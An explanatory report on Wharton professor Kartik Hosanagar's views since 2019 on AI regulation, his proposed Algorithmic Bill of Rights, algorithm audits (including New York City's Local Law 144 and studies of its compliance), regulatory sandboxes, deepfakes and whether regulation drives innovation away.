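# Kartik Hosanagar on AI regulation and algorithm audits since 2019

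## Hosanagar's 2019 proposals and his public statements since

Kartik Hosanagar is a professor at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, who studies how algorithms affect what people buy, watch and read. In March 2019 he published *A Human's Guide to Machine Intelligence*, a book for general readers about decisions that companies and public bodies hand to software, from film recommendations to the risk scores that American judges consult before sentencing. Near its end he proposed an Algorithmic Bill of Rights, a list of protections that people affected by automated decisions should expect. He has since spoken about how far governments should regulate AI and about algorithm audits, which are structured tests of an automated system for errors, bias, privacy problems or other harms. The record is small and consists mostly of interviews, several with Wharton's own publications,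 along with a few short essays and one panel discussion.

Hosanagar came to the subject through online commerce. He studied electronics in India and earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University, where he took a course taught by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research. He said in a 2023 interview with Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online business journal, that the course got him interested in AI, but he went on to work on e-commerce and internet advertising. Then a student asked him how the personalised recommendations on Amazon and Netflix were affecting the kinds of products and media people consume.

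His research on that question compared two designs. Amazon's recommends what other customers with similar purchases have bought, while the one used by the music service Pandora matches songs to a listener's taste on more than 150 musical attributes. He found that the Amazon design tends to favour items that are already popular, because it works from what others are consuming, and that the Pandora design does better with little-known songs. Most people at the time believed that all recommendation algorithms helped obscure work find an audience, Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton in 2019. He offered his finding as an example of a design choice with consequences its engineers had not intended.

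In most of his 2019 interviews, he also said that recommendations drive over a third of choices on Amazon and more than 80 percent of viewing on Netflix. These figures are weaker evidence of influence than his comparison of designs, because they measure how often a choice began with a recommendation but not how often people would have made the same choice without one.

Hosanagar now co-directs Wharton Human-AI Research, the school's AI research centre, according to his faculty profile, Wharton's *Kartik Hosanagar*. He also co-founded Yodle, an online advertising firm that Web.com later bought, and Jumpcut Media, which makes AI tools for film and television companies. A conference biography, CommerceNext's *Kartik Hosanagar*, adds that the firm Cinelytic has acquired Jumpcut and that he recently founded Bodhium Labs, a research lab for AI and "agentic commerce", in which AI agents shop on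 a customer's behalf. He therefore has a business interest in the rules that govern AI companies.

### The Algorithmic Bill of Rights

Hosanagar took the name from the first ten amendments to the US Constitution. In Wharton's *Humans in Control*, a set of interview highlights from May 2019, he explained that the founders added those amendments because they feared the federal government they were creating would be too powerful. He argued that people now have a similar worry about technology companies and that his list would protect consumers from the algorithms those companies use.

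The first item is transparency about data. A person whose loan application fails should know that an algorithm made the decision and what information went into it, which may be more than the person supplied. In *AI Assistants or Digital Despots*, a 2019 essay for the university's alumni magazine, the Penn Gazette, Hosanagar gave an example from his own search for a babysitter. A start-up called Predictim offered to scan applicants' Facebook and Twitter posts and score each person from 1 to 5 on four traits, including bullying and drug abuse. He tried it on family and friends. The company then paused its launch under press criticism and later shut down.

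Most critics of Predictim objected to the invasion of privacy. Hosanagar thought this concern was legitimate but secondary, because human employers also look through applicants' social media. He was more troubled that Predictim gave no evidence that swearing online is related to being a reliable babysitter, and that a rejected sitter had no way to understand or contest the score.

Hosanagar also called for an explanation of the decision itself. In VentureBeat's *How to control algorithms that want to run your life*, an interview from the day his book came out, he said that a person refused credit should learn the three or four factors that counted most. If one of them is the applicant's address, which correlates with race, the explanation exposes a likely source of bias. He pointed to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, as a precedent for such explanations.

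Hosanagar did not want companies to publish their source code. In The Verge's *A technology expert gives four suggestions on how to rein in algorithms*, another interview from March 2019, he called regulators' efforts to make them do so misdirected, because publication would violate a company's intellectual property and tell users little. He cited a Stanford University experiment in which an algorithm adjusted students' marks to even out strict and lenient graders. Some students were told almost nothing about the adjustment, some received a general account, and some received everything, including the raw data. The last group showed no more trust than the first. Hosanagar concluded that users do not need to know an algorithm's inner workings to trust it or to understand what it is doing. The experiment as he described it supports only the claim about trust. A student who suspected a mistake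 in the adjustment might well have needed the raw data to prove it.

The third item, user control, includes different degrees of power. Hosanagar's usual example was Facebook. He said that around 2017, a user who saw a false story in the news feed had no way to report it, but by 2019 the user could flag the post in two clicks and human moderators could then act. He also wanted people to be able to tell a smart speaker to stop listening, and passengers to be able to intervene when a driverless car makes choices they dislike. A passenger who takes over the car has more power than a user who flags a post, because Facebook still decides what to do about the post. For mortgages, he told The Verge, control would mean protesting the use of a variable such as ZIP code, which an applicant can do only after receiving an explanation.

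The last item is a duty for users, which Hosanagar described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In new book, Wharton prof shows how Facebook, Amazon, and Netflix algorithms* (18 March 2019) as "not a right so much as it is a responsibility". He argued that people should stop using algorithms passively and find out how the software changes their decisions. They can then vote for representatives who understand the technology, or leave a service whose use of data they find unacceptable. In his view, user pressure led directly to Facebook's 2019 plans to encrypt messages. But he also called Facebook, Google and Amazon monopolies, conceded to VentureBeat that people who uninstall such apps eventually come back, and said that individual action alone would not solve the problem.

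Only some versions of Hosanagar's bill of rights include an audit. In the Penn Gazette essay, he named transparency and user control as pillars and added that companies should "be required to have an audit process in place". He counted all of this as the bill of rights and left out the user's responsibility. In *The Ethics of AI and Automated Decisions*, a text for the diaspora organisation Indiaspora, he merged the two kinds of transparency into one pillar and made auditing one of the four. Under this version, people have a right to expect that an audit team has reviewed an algorithm before a company uses it.

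The version in the business magazine Fast Company seems to have no such pillar. A summary by his research centre, Wharton Human-AI Research's *We need an algorithmic bill of rights before algorithms do us wrong*, lists the four as access to information about training data, an understanding of how the algorithm works, some control over it, and the responsibility to be aware of unanticipated consequences. The summary confusingly credits these pillars to Michael Kearns, a machine learning researcher. However, Penn Today's item of the same title confirms that Hosanagar wrote the article, and the pillars match those he described to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

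He argued for audits in several other interviews that year, so the omission has little significance. It is less clear whether an audit is a right that individuals can claim or a duty on companies. A rejected applicant can demand an explanation and use it, but an audit takes place before the applicant encounters the system and helps them only if the company did it properly. An audit therefore fits more naturally as a duty on companies.

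### Voluntary adoption or regulation

In TechTarget's 2019 *How to address the hidden risks of algorithmic decision making*, Hosanagar described two ways a list of rights could take effect. Ideally, the large technology companies would adopt "something like this", audit themselves against it and release the audit reports to win back consumers' trust. The more formal route was regulation, perhaps with an algorithmic safety board to oversee companies. He preferred to begin with the companies, saying that regulation can easily "go overboard" and that "a good start" would be for them to announce what they would do on their own.

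Hosanagar appealed partly to companies' self-interest. He argued that carelessness risked a backlash from consumers and possibly regulators, and that acting early on transparency was one way to prevent very heavy privacy regulation in the United States. In the highlights that Wharton published, he also said that technology had been a major source of American growth and jobs since 2008, and that the country might fall behind China if the government approached it with "a very heavy hand."

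Hosanagar sounded more supportive of government involvement in other interviews from the same year. He told The Verge that "we should have more regulation". In the Penn Gazette he doubted that industry would embrace explanations of algorithmic decisions "without pressure from above". When VentureBeat asked about Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposal to break up Amazon, Facebook and Google, he opposed it as costly and argued instead for tighter regulation and more care over future mergers. His model was the antitrust case against Microsoft, which ended with constraints on the company's conduct without breaking it up.

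The most consistent reading is that he wanted both routes and thought companies should move first. The law firm Baker Botts (2023) described the bill of rights as a "self-governance contract between companies and citizens", which covers only the voluntary route.

The safety board was the most concrete part of the government route, though he gave few details about it in these interviews. He compared it with two independent federal bodies, the Federal Reserve and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives markets. He told VentureBeat that lawmakers were in a "cat-and-mouse game" with the technology, which had turned into something new by the time they understood one version. He said an independent board of experts could educate them and help set the mandate. He described a somewhat different job to The Verge, saying the board would provide best practices to industry,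 exercise some oversight and look into complaints.

An advisory panel could do the teaching, but oversight like the futures commission's requires legal powers. Hosanagar did not say whether his board could demand documents, impose fines or keep a product off the market, so it is hard to tell how far the proposal goes beyond voluntary adoption.

CommerceNext's biography of Hosanagar credits his book, which proposed a bill of rights, with influencing the AI Bill of Rights that the White House published in 2022. The biography offers no evidence of this influence, and the overlap in name and subject does not establish it.

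### Interviews and a panel, 2023 to 2024

Hosanagar made his later comments on regulation after chatbots such as ChatGPT had changed what most people meant by AI. The algorithms in his 2019 examples mostly ranked or scored things, such as news feeds or loan applicants. By 2023, interviewers were asking him about systems that write text and imitate singers.

The earliest of these conversations is Hosanagar's May 2023 interview with Dan Loney for the Wharton podcast *Ripple Effect*. A shortened version appeared that autumn in Wharton Magazine's *The Rise of AI*. Loney asked about the recent calls to slow AI development. Hosanagar called the concerns legitimate but doubted that a six-month pause was feasible or would change anything. He put his hopes in educating politicians as well as engineers over ten years or so. In the full transcript at Knowledge at Wharton, he also repeated his 2019 position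 that companies must audit their AI sufficiently before releasing it in settings such as hiring and lending.

Later in 2023 Hosanagar appeared on the opening episode of "AI in Focus", a series hosted by Wharton's vice dean of analytics, Eric Bradlow, with Stefano Puntoni, a marketing professor and his co-director at Wharton's AI centre. Most of the conversation was about jobs and productivity, and regulation came up only near the end. Hosanagar told Knowledge at Wharton that regulators were "going to struggle" because they move linearly while the technology moves exponentially, and that they would need help from researchers. He had made much the same complaint about lawmakers in 2019, when he proposed the safety board as a remedy. This time he proposed no new institution and offered the work of his research centre.

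He made his fullest statement on regulation since the book on 18 November 2024, about two weeks after Donald Trump won a second term as president. He was speaking on a one-hour panel in Wharton's "Policies That Work" series, held on campus and streamed on LinkedIn. Puntoni moderated, and the other panellist was Kevin Werbach, a Wharton professor of legal studies. Wharton's event page, *AI, Technology, and the Role of Regulation* (2024), notes that Werbach had earlier worked on technology policy at the Federal Communications Commission and lists Hosanagar as a member of the US Defense Department's AI advisory council.

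On the panel he argued for rules aimed at particular harms and for supervised trials of new products, according to Knowledge at Wharton's write-up. Much of what the write-up attributes to him is paraphrase, and it mentions neither the Algorithmic Bill of Rights nor the safety board. He also warned against counting on Silicon Valley to adopt "a governance-first approach". In 2019 he had hoped that the large technology companies would voluntarily take the first step, so the remark suggests that he expected less of them five years later, though he had never thought goodwill alone would be enough.

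Hosanagar has continued to study bias in his technical research. In an undated podcast for Knowledge at Wharton, he and Pushkar Shukla, a doctoral candidate, presented a tool that detects stereotypes in AI-generated images, but neither proposed anything for regulators. In 2025 Hosanagar turned mostly to work, education and creativity in his newsletter and podcast, *Creative Intelligence*, with episodes on reskilling and AI in schools. None of the titles up to July of that year concerns regulation. He appears to have made no public statement on AI regulation in 2025 or 2026.

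## His case for auditing algorithms before use

Hosanagar's case for audits starts by comparing algorithms with the people they assist or replace. In 2023, he told Knowledge at Wharton that the alternative to AI in courts and hiring was "fundamentally flawed human decision-makers who have their own biases". He thought AI's biases were probably easier to detect and correct than people's. According to Knowledge at Wharton's write-up of the November 2024 panel, he added that people can hide their biases behind plausible explanations. An auditor can run software on thousands of job applications, change only the applicant's sex, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a judge.

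He made much the same argument in 2019 in *Algorithms are everywhere*, an interview with the university's student newspaper, The Daily Pennsylvanian. He said that anyone who rejects a technology should ask what the alternative is and whether the technology can be improved. He had found that the alternative was almost always very poor and that the problems were fixable.

Hosanagar wants algorithms audited before use because of their scale. He said on the panel that a biased judge affects a few thousand lives, while a biased system that guides judges' sentencing affects millions. He had made the same comparison in his 2019 essay for Indiaspora, where he also claimed that algorithms are "on average less biased than humans". The essay gives no evidence for that claim, and it cites research that found racial bias in courtroom risk scores.

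Comparing one judge with one tool slightly exaggerates the difference in reach, because a sentencing tool in national use guides thousands of judges, whose own biases would together also affect millions of people. The more important difference is probably uniformity. A job seeker rejected by one prejudiced manager may do better with the next, but if every employer buys the same screening tool, the same person may be rejected everywhere. Uniformity also makes an audit more useful, since one test covers every employer that uses the tool in the same way.

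Employers and judges use tools differently. Puntoni pointed out on the panel that bias can emerge from how people interact with an algorithm. If judges follow a high risk score for some defendants and disregard it for others, testing the software alone will not reveal the bias.

### What an audit would involve

Hosanagar's statements from 2019 are fairly consistent, although he did not set out a full procedure in his interviews. He told VentureBeat that large companies should audit algorithms before rolling them out, but only "in certain socially important spheres". He cited banking as a precedent, where regulators required audits of some models after the 2008 financial crisis.

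The Indiaspora essay has the fullest list of what auditors would test. They would stress-test the algorithm for failures and check it for bias, effects on privacy and vulnerability to adversarial attacks, which are inputs designed to fool it. A tool that screens CVs, for example, might reject a good candidate because of an unusual page layout, or produce a score that reveals a pregnancy. An applicant might also try to fool it by hiding keywords in white text.

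Hosanagar told The Verge that auditors need more access than ordinary users and must be independent of the team that built the model. Another department of the same company could count as independent. He went further in The Daily Pennsylvanian, where he called for "external teams". He told TechTarget that he also wanted companies to publish the results. He hoped companies would start auditing voluntarily, but he also supported regulation.

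He said little about what happens after release. Yet he told VentureBeat that systems which learn from data keep improving but also become more unpredictable. A tool that passes an audit may therefore behave differently after its maker retrains it, so his account seems to imply that audits should be repeated.

In 2023 he gave much less detail. He told Knowledge at Wharton only that companies must audit their AI "sufficiently before they release it" in socially consequential settings, and did not mention outside teams or published reports. Taken literally, this is a much lower standard, because a company could comply by testing its own product in private and deciding that the test was sufficient. But it was one sentence in a long interview, so it's weak evidence that he had changed his mind. The write-up of the 2024 panel does not mention audits. In it, he recommends technical remedies, such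 as bias-detection tools and resampling, which adjusts how often a model is trained on data from under-represented groups.

### Two examples of hidden bias

In the 2023 episode of Knowledge at Wharton's *Artificial Intelligence is Here* with Bradlow and Puntoni, Hosanagar gave the hypothetical example of asking an image generator for a picture of a child studying astronomy. If all 100 images showed a boy, he said, "then you know there's an issue". He added that these models do have such biases because of their training data.

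He then asked how anyone could judge a single image. A user who requests one picture and gets a boy learns almost nothing about whether the model is biased, because a balanced model would also draw a boy half the time. Only someone who can generate many images will find the bias, because a balanced model has a 1 in 1,024 chance of drawing ten boys in a row and less than a one in a million trillion trillion chance of drawing 100.

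This is also the best reason to have audits as well as explanations. A rejected job applicant who receives an explanation, as the Algorithmic Bill of Rights would require, might notice a suspicious factor such as her address, but she still could not tell whether the tool rejects women more often than men.

For that, an auditor has to compare groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 400 men and 250 women apply for a job, and that a screening tool advances 120 of the men and 50 of the women. The selection rates are 30 percent and 20 percent. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives what auditors call the impact ratio:

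(50 ÷ 250) ÷ (120 ÷ 400) = 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67

Under the US four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. To meet the threshold, the tool would have to advance ten more women, raising the women's rate to 24 percent.

A low ratio does not prove discrimination. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits* (2025) that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb". The rule is especially unreliable for small groups. If five men and five women apply and the tool advances three men and two women, the ratio is again 0.67, but advancing one more woman would close the gap.

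The ratio also doesn't measure whether a tool picks good workers. Predictim, the babysitter-screening company, could have passed the four-fifths test with meaningless scores, as long as they produced similar selection rates for every group.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City has required this kind of calculation since July 2023, when Local Law 144 took effect. Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tools every year for bias by race and sex. They must also publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers less than Hosanagar's proposed audit, since it leaves out privacy, attacks and other failures. But it makes a yearly audit a legal duty, so it is a useful test of how such a duty works.

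The first results were poor. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students posed as job seekers in autumn 2023 and searched for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, for example because its score outweighs every other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tool does, so two companies could use the same software and reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", because an outsider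 who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer needed one. Their sample also consisted largely of employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students submitted no applications, so they would have missed any notice sent after an application.

The published reports looked reassuring, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Wright and colleagues suspected that employers were withholding bad results, because several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could lawfully publish a bad result and keep using the tool, but publication would give evidence to anyone who wanted to sue.

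Gerchick and colleagues later assembled a larger collection of 44 reports covering 116 audits, published up to early November 2024. In 53 percent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Each audit contains many ratios and a single low one is enough to count, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems. The collection does show that audits can find possible discrimination and that some employers publish the results.

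Missing data was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and auditors leave those people out of the ratios. If the invented employer's tool instead advanced 65 of the 250 women, their rate would be 26 percent and the ratio would be 0.87, which passes. But there might also be 60 applicants of unknown sex. If all of them were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 65 out of 310, or 21 percent, and the ratio would fall to 0.70. If all were women whom it advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.34.

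Gerchick and colleagues calculated such bounds for the real audits and found that 70 percent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case, which they accept is unlikely. When they made the more plausible assumption that the missing applicants had the same demographic mix as the known ones, the share was 28 percent, which still leaves a good deal of doubt about the passing results.

Their findings also show a problem with testing before release. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, records from employers' actual use of a tool. A new tool has no such records, so its auditor must use test data, and the quality of test data varied widely. One auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which reveals nothing about how the tool treats real people. An audit before release could catch some faults, but probably only a later one with real applicants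 could confirm the selection rates.

Enforcement has been weak as well. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed the city department responsible for the law and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff checked 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

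### Standards, payment and access

Better enforcement would increase the number of audits but not their quality. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, observe that the city's rules leave auditors to decide how to gain access to an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The rules also do not specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision, a gap that Puntoni's remark about human users points to. A company can therefore seek out a lenient auditor. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor that judged tools to have "passed" although most applicants' demographic data was missing. They found no published audit by that auditor with a failing result.

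Public standards could make audits more reliable. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* argues that audits become reliable only once someone has settled who conducts them, what they examine, why and how. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a standard format and a public archive, run by the enforcement agency, that would stop employers from overwriting old results. Hosanagar's proposed safety board could have helped set such standards, since he wanted it to issue best practices. However, if the standard is fixed, companies may tune their tools to the number that auditors check and neglect everything else.

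The conflict of interest created by payment is harder to fix. Local Law 144 excludes auditors with a financial stake in the employer or the result, but the employer still chooses and pays the auditor. Wright and colleagues point to air-quality monitoring, where researchers have caught third-party auditors fabricating data. A contract can help by protecting the auditor's right to publish. When the hiring-software company pymetrics paid a Northeastern University team to audit its product, the agreement reserved the team's right to publish its results, according to the project's page, *Algorithm Audits*. This prevents a company from suppressing an unfavorable report, although the company still decides whether to commission an audit.

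Another possible reply is accreditation. An auditor that could lose its licence for careless work would have a reason to resist pressure from clients. But companies could still pick the most lenient auditor on the approved list, so a stronger version would have the regulator assign auditors.

Auditors also need access to the system. Most employers lease their hiring tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically sees the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings. The city can regulate employers within its borders but not vendors based elsewhere, so guaranteeing access would require a law that binds vendors, probably at the state or federal level.

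Hosanagar himself addressed researchers' access to data on 31 March 2022, at an online summit on social media hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Twitter and Meta had published studies of their own algorithms. He did not dispute the findings, but he objected that such studies "go through internal approvals", so outsiders never learn about those the companies hold back, as TechRepublic's *4 ideas for understanding and managing the power of algorithms* reports. He wanted platforms to give outside researchers the data. Wright and colleagues suspected the same problem in New York, where the public may be seeing mainly the favourable audits.

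Accounts of that panel differ on what Hosanagar asked technology companies to share. Krass wrote in *Transparency*, an article for MIT, that Hosanagar called on them to open their source code to researchers and the public, which would reverse his 2019 objection to publishing source code. TechRepublic reported that he suggested an "open source approach" in a looser sense, in which companies share what they have learned, as they already do about running data centres. The apparent reversal is doubtful, because TechRepublic's version fits his earlier position better and Krass gives only a paraphrase.

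He also said at the summit that "regulations alone are not going to solve this", because platforms change too quickly and companies would have to do more than follow the letter of the law. The EU has since tested part of this claim with its Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to provide access to data for algorithmic transparency. In *The Accountability Paradox*, Burnat and Davidson (2025) examined X, Reddit, TikTok and Meta and found a growing mismatch between the law and the platforms' restrictions on their APIs, the interfaces through which outside software retrieves data, which suggests that a legal right to data also needs enforcement.

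An auditor with full access to an AI developer's systems would still miss some bias. An auditor at OpenAI, for example, would have trouble finding bias in how a particular bank uses OpenAI's model to assess loans, so the bank would need its own audit.

### Lawsuits and training data

Hosanagar expects the courts to hold companies responsible where regulators do not. In the 2023 interview he warned that a company whose AI makes biased decisions about loans or job applicants "exposes itself to litigation". That year the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, over software that automatically rejected older applicants. On the 2024 panel Werbach called liability a "very powerful tool" and cited an Illinois law on biometric data, under which Facebook paid users $650 million and shut down its photo-tagging technology.

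Lawsuits give companies a reason to audit, but they also make it risky to publish the results. Wright and colleagues put the maximum penalty for ignoring Local Law 144 at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a discrimination case can cost far more. A company's lawyers might reasonably advise it to skip the audit or keep the report private. Hosanagar wanted published audits and expected lawsuits, but he did not discuss this conflict. One remedy is a safe harbour, a rule that protects companies from liability for what they disclose. Wright and colleagues found that no federal body had offered one for these audits. A safe harbour that was too broad would take away the evidence a rejected applicant needs to win a case.

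He raised different legal questions about generative AI. His example was a song released in 2023 that imitated the rapper Drake and became popular before listeners learned it was made with AI. On the input side, he asked whether musicians had consented to their work being used as training data and whether they would be suitably compensated. On the output side, he asked whether anyone may release a new track in Drake's voice, or Elvis's, without permission.

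He put these as open questions and did not propose a licensing scheme. He also saw a practical obstacle to payment, since nobody knows how to determine that 2 percent of the payment for a new song should go to Jay-Z and 3 percent to Drake. A company could instead pay a flat fee for each song it trains on, though the fee would not reflect how much any one song contributed. His 2019 bill of rights would have helped with consent because it included a right to know how companies had collected their training data. A musician has to know that a company used her recording before she can object or ask for payment.

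Hosanagar predicted "a lot of lawsuits in the next two to three years" because he expected lawmakers to be slow. The suits came, and Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* describes disputes across the creative industries over companies that trained models on copyrighted work and could then compete with the people who made it.

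## His case for narrow rules and supervised trials

At the November 2024 panel, Hosanagar recommended issue-specific regulation, meaning rules that target one harm, such as financial fraud or deepfakes, rather than AI in general. Deepfakes are synthetic audio, images or video that can pass for recordings of real people or events. He also recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new products under a regulator's supervision and both track the results.

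Hosanagar argues for narrow rules because broad ones would burden businesses that use AI harmlessly. General-purpose models, such as large language models and image generators, have many uses, most of them harmless. A rule for the whole category would bring "compliance headaches" to "hundreds of other use cases that are harmless", he said, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Suppose 300 businesses use an image model and only three make videos of real people. If a law required every business using such a model to file a risk assessment, all 300 would have to write one, while a law on deepfakes would require one only from the three that make those videos.

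The saving depends on who has to comply. If the law requires only the developer to assess the model, one assessment covers all its customers. The developer might raise its prices or remove a useful feature, but its customers would have no paperwork. Hosanagar's argument is therefore strong against general duties on everyone who uses AI, but weaker against duties on the few companies that build the models.

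The write-up does not explain what a narrow rule on financial fraud would contain. Fraud using a cloned voice is already a crime, so a new rule would have to do more than prohibit it. It might require banks to confirm unusual transfers through a second channel, which would help a company whose accountant gets a call from a fake chief executive.

Singapore already regulates AI much as Hosanagar recommends. According to Digital Watch Observatory's *How Trust and Safety Drive Innovation and Sustainable Growth*, Singaporean official Denise Wong has described an approach that regulates clear harms, such as deepfakes in elections, and leaves broader issues to sectoral rules and codes of practice. On the panel, Hosanagar called the country's Model AI Governance Framework business friendly.

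### Deepfakes and AI literacy

Hosanagar ranked deepfakes first among the issues that need regulators' attention because they "can create civil unrest, and democracies should be worried about it". He also mentioned fraud and pornography. Deepfakes became much easier to make the following year, when OpenAI released Sora 2, an app whose "cameo" feature puts a real person's likeness into generated video. Tech Policy Press' *Generative AI is Neither Too Unprecedented Nor Too New to Regulate* reports that users made thousands of deepfakes of real people, some without consent, and calls the app's protections against impersonation weak.

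Lawmakers in Washington and Brussels have since passed bans on sexual deepfakes, although Hosanagar's main worry was political unrest. Sexual deepfakes are probably easier to legislate against because a sexual image of an identifiable person who did not consent is harmful in almost any context, while a fake video of a politician might be a campaign lie or an obvious joke.

He put education above any of these rules. He said he would require every middle and high school to teach AI literacy, and every student to create deepfakes. He argued that after making a few, people start to realise that "Everything I see has to be questioned". The proposal extends the responsibility that his 2019 bill of rights gave to users.

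He offered no evidence that the exercise works, though it could plausibly help people avoid fraud. A student who has cloned her own voice in a few minutes has good reason to hang up and ring back when a relative calls asking for money. But general suspicion can also do harm. A politician filmed taking a bribe can call the recording a fake, and people who have learned to question everything may believe him. The lessons would therefore also need to teach students how to check whether a recording is real.

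Literacy helps the victims of sexual deepfakes much less. A girl's classmates can humiliate her with a fake image even if they all know it is fake. Schools would also have to make sure students used only their own faces or those of people who had agreed.

### How a regulatory sandbox works

Hosanagar gave two examples of sandboxes. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, runs one for financial uses of AI, and Dubai has one for emerging technologies. In *AI regulatory sandboxes*, Marcelin (2026) traces the idea to British regulation of financial technology in 2016. Regulators typically relax some rules during the trial and advise the company on how to meet the rest.

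Article 57 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, sets out the procedure in detail. A start-up with a tool that assesses loan applications, for example, would first agree a plan with the authority, covering what it will test, for how long and with what safeguards. It would then try out the tool, possibly on real borrowers, while the authority gives guidance and looks for risks to people's rights, health and safety. If the start-up cannot reduce a serious risk, the authority can stop the trial.

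At the end of the trial, the authority writes an exit report on the results, which the start-up can use as evidence that its tool complies with the Act. If the start-up kept to the plan and followed the guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaking the Act during the trial, but a borrower harmed by the test can still sue.

In Singapore, the Monetary Authority would be the natural supervisor for this trial because lending is a financial service. Dubai's scheme would probably also accept non-financial products, such as a delivery drone.

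A sandbox could also provide the real-world data that pre-release audits lack, because auditors could compare approval rates among actual applicants before a tool is released more widely. Singapore has tried something similar in its AI assurance sandbox, where developers and testers evaluated systems in real settings, including recruitment, as Galvez (2026) reports for the news service MLex.

A small trial is still likely to miss rare faults. A fault that affects one user in 10,000 has less than a 10 percent chance of appearing among 1,000 users. The public may also learn little from a trial, because the EU's rules allow an exit report to be published only if both the company and the authority agree. Hosanagar had objected to a similar company veto at Twitter and Meta.

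Most of the evidence that sandboxes work comes from British fintech. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025), companies that completed testing in the British sandbox received 6.6 times as much fintech investment as their peers, and the sandbox cut the average time for market authorisation by 40 percent. The investment figure probably overstates the effect because it counts only companies that finished successfully. However, a study cited in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) also found that participants raised significantly more capital than similar companies outside the sandbox.

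The benefit to the public is much less certain. Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, concludes that the evidence shows gains for participating companies but not whether their innovations help anyone else. For example, a lender that has been through a sandbox may attract investors, but that isn't evidence that it treats borrowers fairly.

The EU has little experience with AI sandboxes. Spain opened its sandbox in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems, and by May 2026 only one of the 27 member states had one in operation. Marcelin warns that companies might choose the country with the least strict sandbox. On 4 December 2026 member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of all kinds, including procedures for ending trials that could cause harm, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

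### Does regulation drive innovation away?

Hosanagar favoured restraint because, he said, "if you over-regulate, then you stifle innovation". He also said the centre of innovation shifts away from states or countries that regulate heavily. These are separate claims, since a rule can slow companies down without making any of them move.

Europe is the usual example. Philip Meissner, a management professor, argues in ESCP Business School's *Can Europe regulate AI without falling behind?* (2026) that the AI Act "has not made Europe stronger in AI" and may already be holding companies back. But most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems do not yet apply, so any effect so far must come largely from companies preparing for them.

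The GDPR is a better test because it has applied since 2018. Leroe-Munoz's *International Research Shows Strict Rules Hinder AI Innovation* describes research that found less AI innovation under strict privacy rules. He works for the Bay Area Council, a business association whose members would benefit from lighter regulation. The research also concerns limits on data, which might affect AI developers differently than a rule on deepfakes would.

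The legal scholar Anu Bradford rejects the idea that regulation explains Europe's weakness in technology. Google, Amazon and Facebook all started in the United States well before the GDPR, so that law cannot be the reason. Bradford also argues that rules can prompt innovation. In The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?*, she gives the example of a feature Apple launched in response to the GDPR, which lets people stop apps from tracking them. This is evidence against the claim that regulation stifles innovation, but not against the claim that innovation moves elsewhere, because Apple is American.

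Individual departures are hard to interpret. When Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent OpenClaw, left to join OpenAI, Charles Dennis wrote on the start-up site TechRound that the move condemned European AI regulation. Yet the complaints in the post he quoted were mainly about investment protection, employee participation and labour law. That fits what Uuk and Tamkivi (2025) argue in *The EU should cut actual red tape, not AI safeguards*, that bureaucracy holds European start-ups back and AI rules are a separate matter. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, but Tamkivi is a venture investor with a stake in start-ups' success.

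A company also cannot escape the AI Act by moving, because the Act covers anyone who sells AI systems in the EU. Labour law, by contrast, depends on where a company employs people. Strict AI rules are therefore more likely to delay products in Europe than to push developers out. The evidence gives Hosanagar some support on the cost of regulation but little on relocation.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

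Hosanagar appears to have made no public comment on the AI Act. Werbach called it "comprehensive, top-down, detailed, and prescriptive" at the panel. Werbach also said that no country was seriously trying to regulate all AI, and that governments were focusing on use cases or risk.

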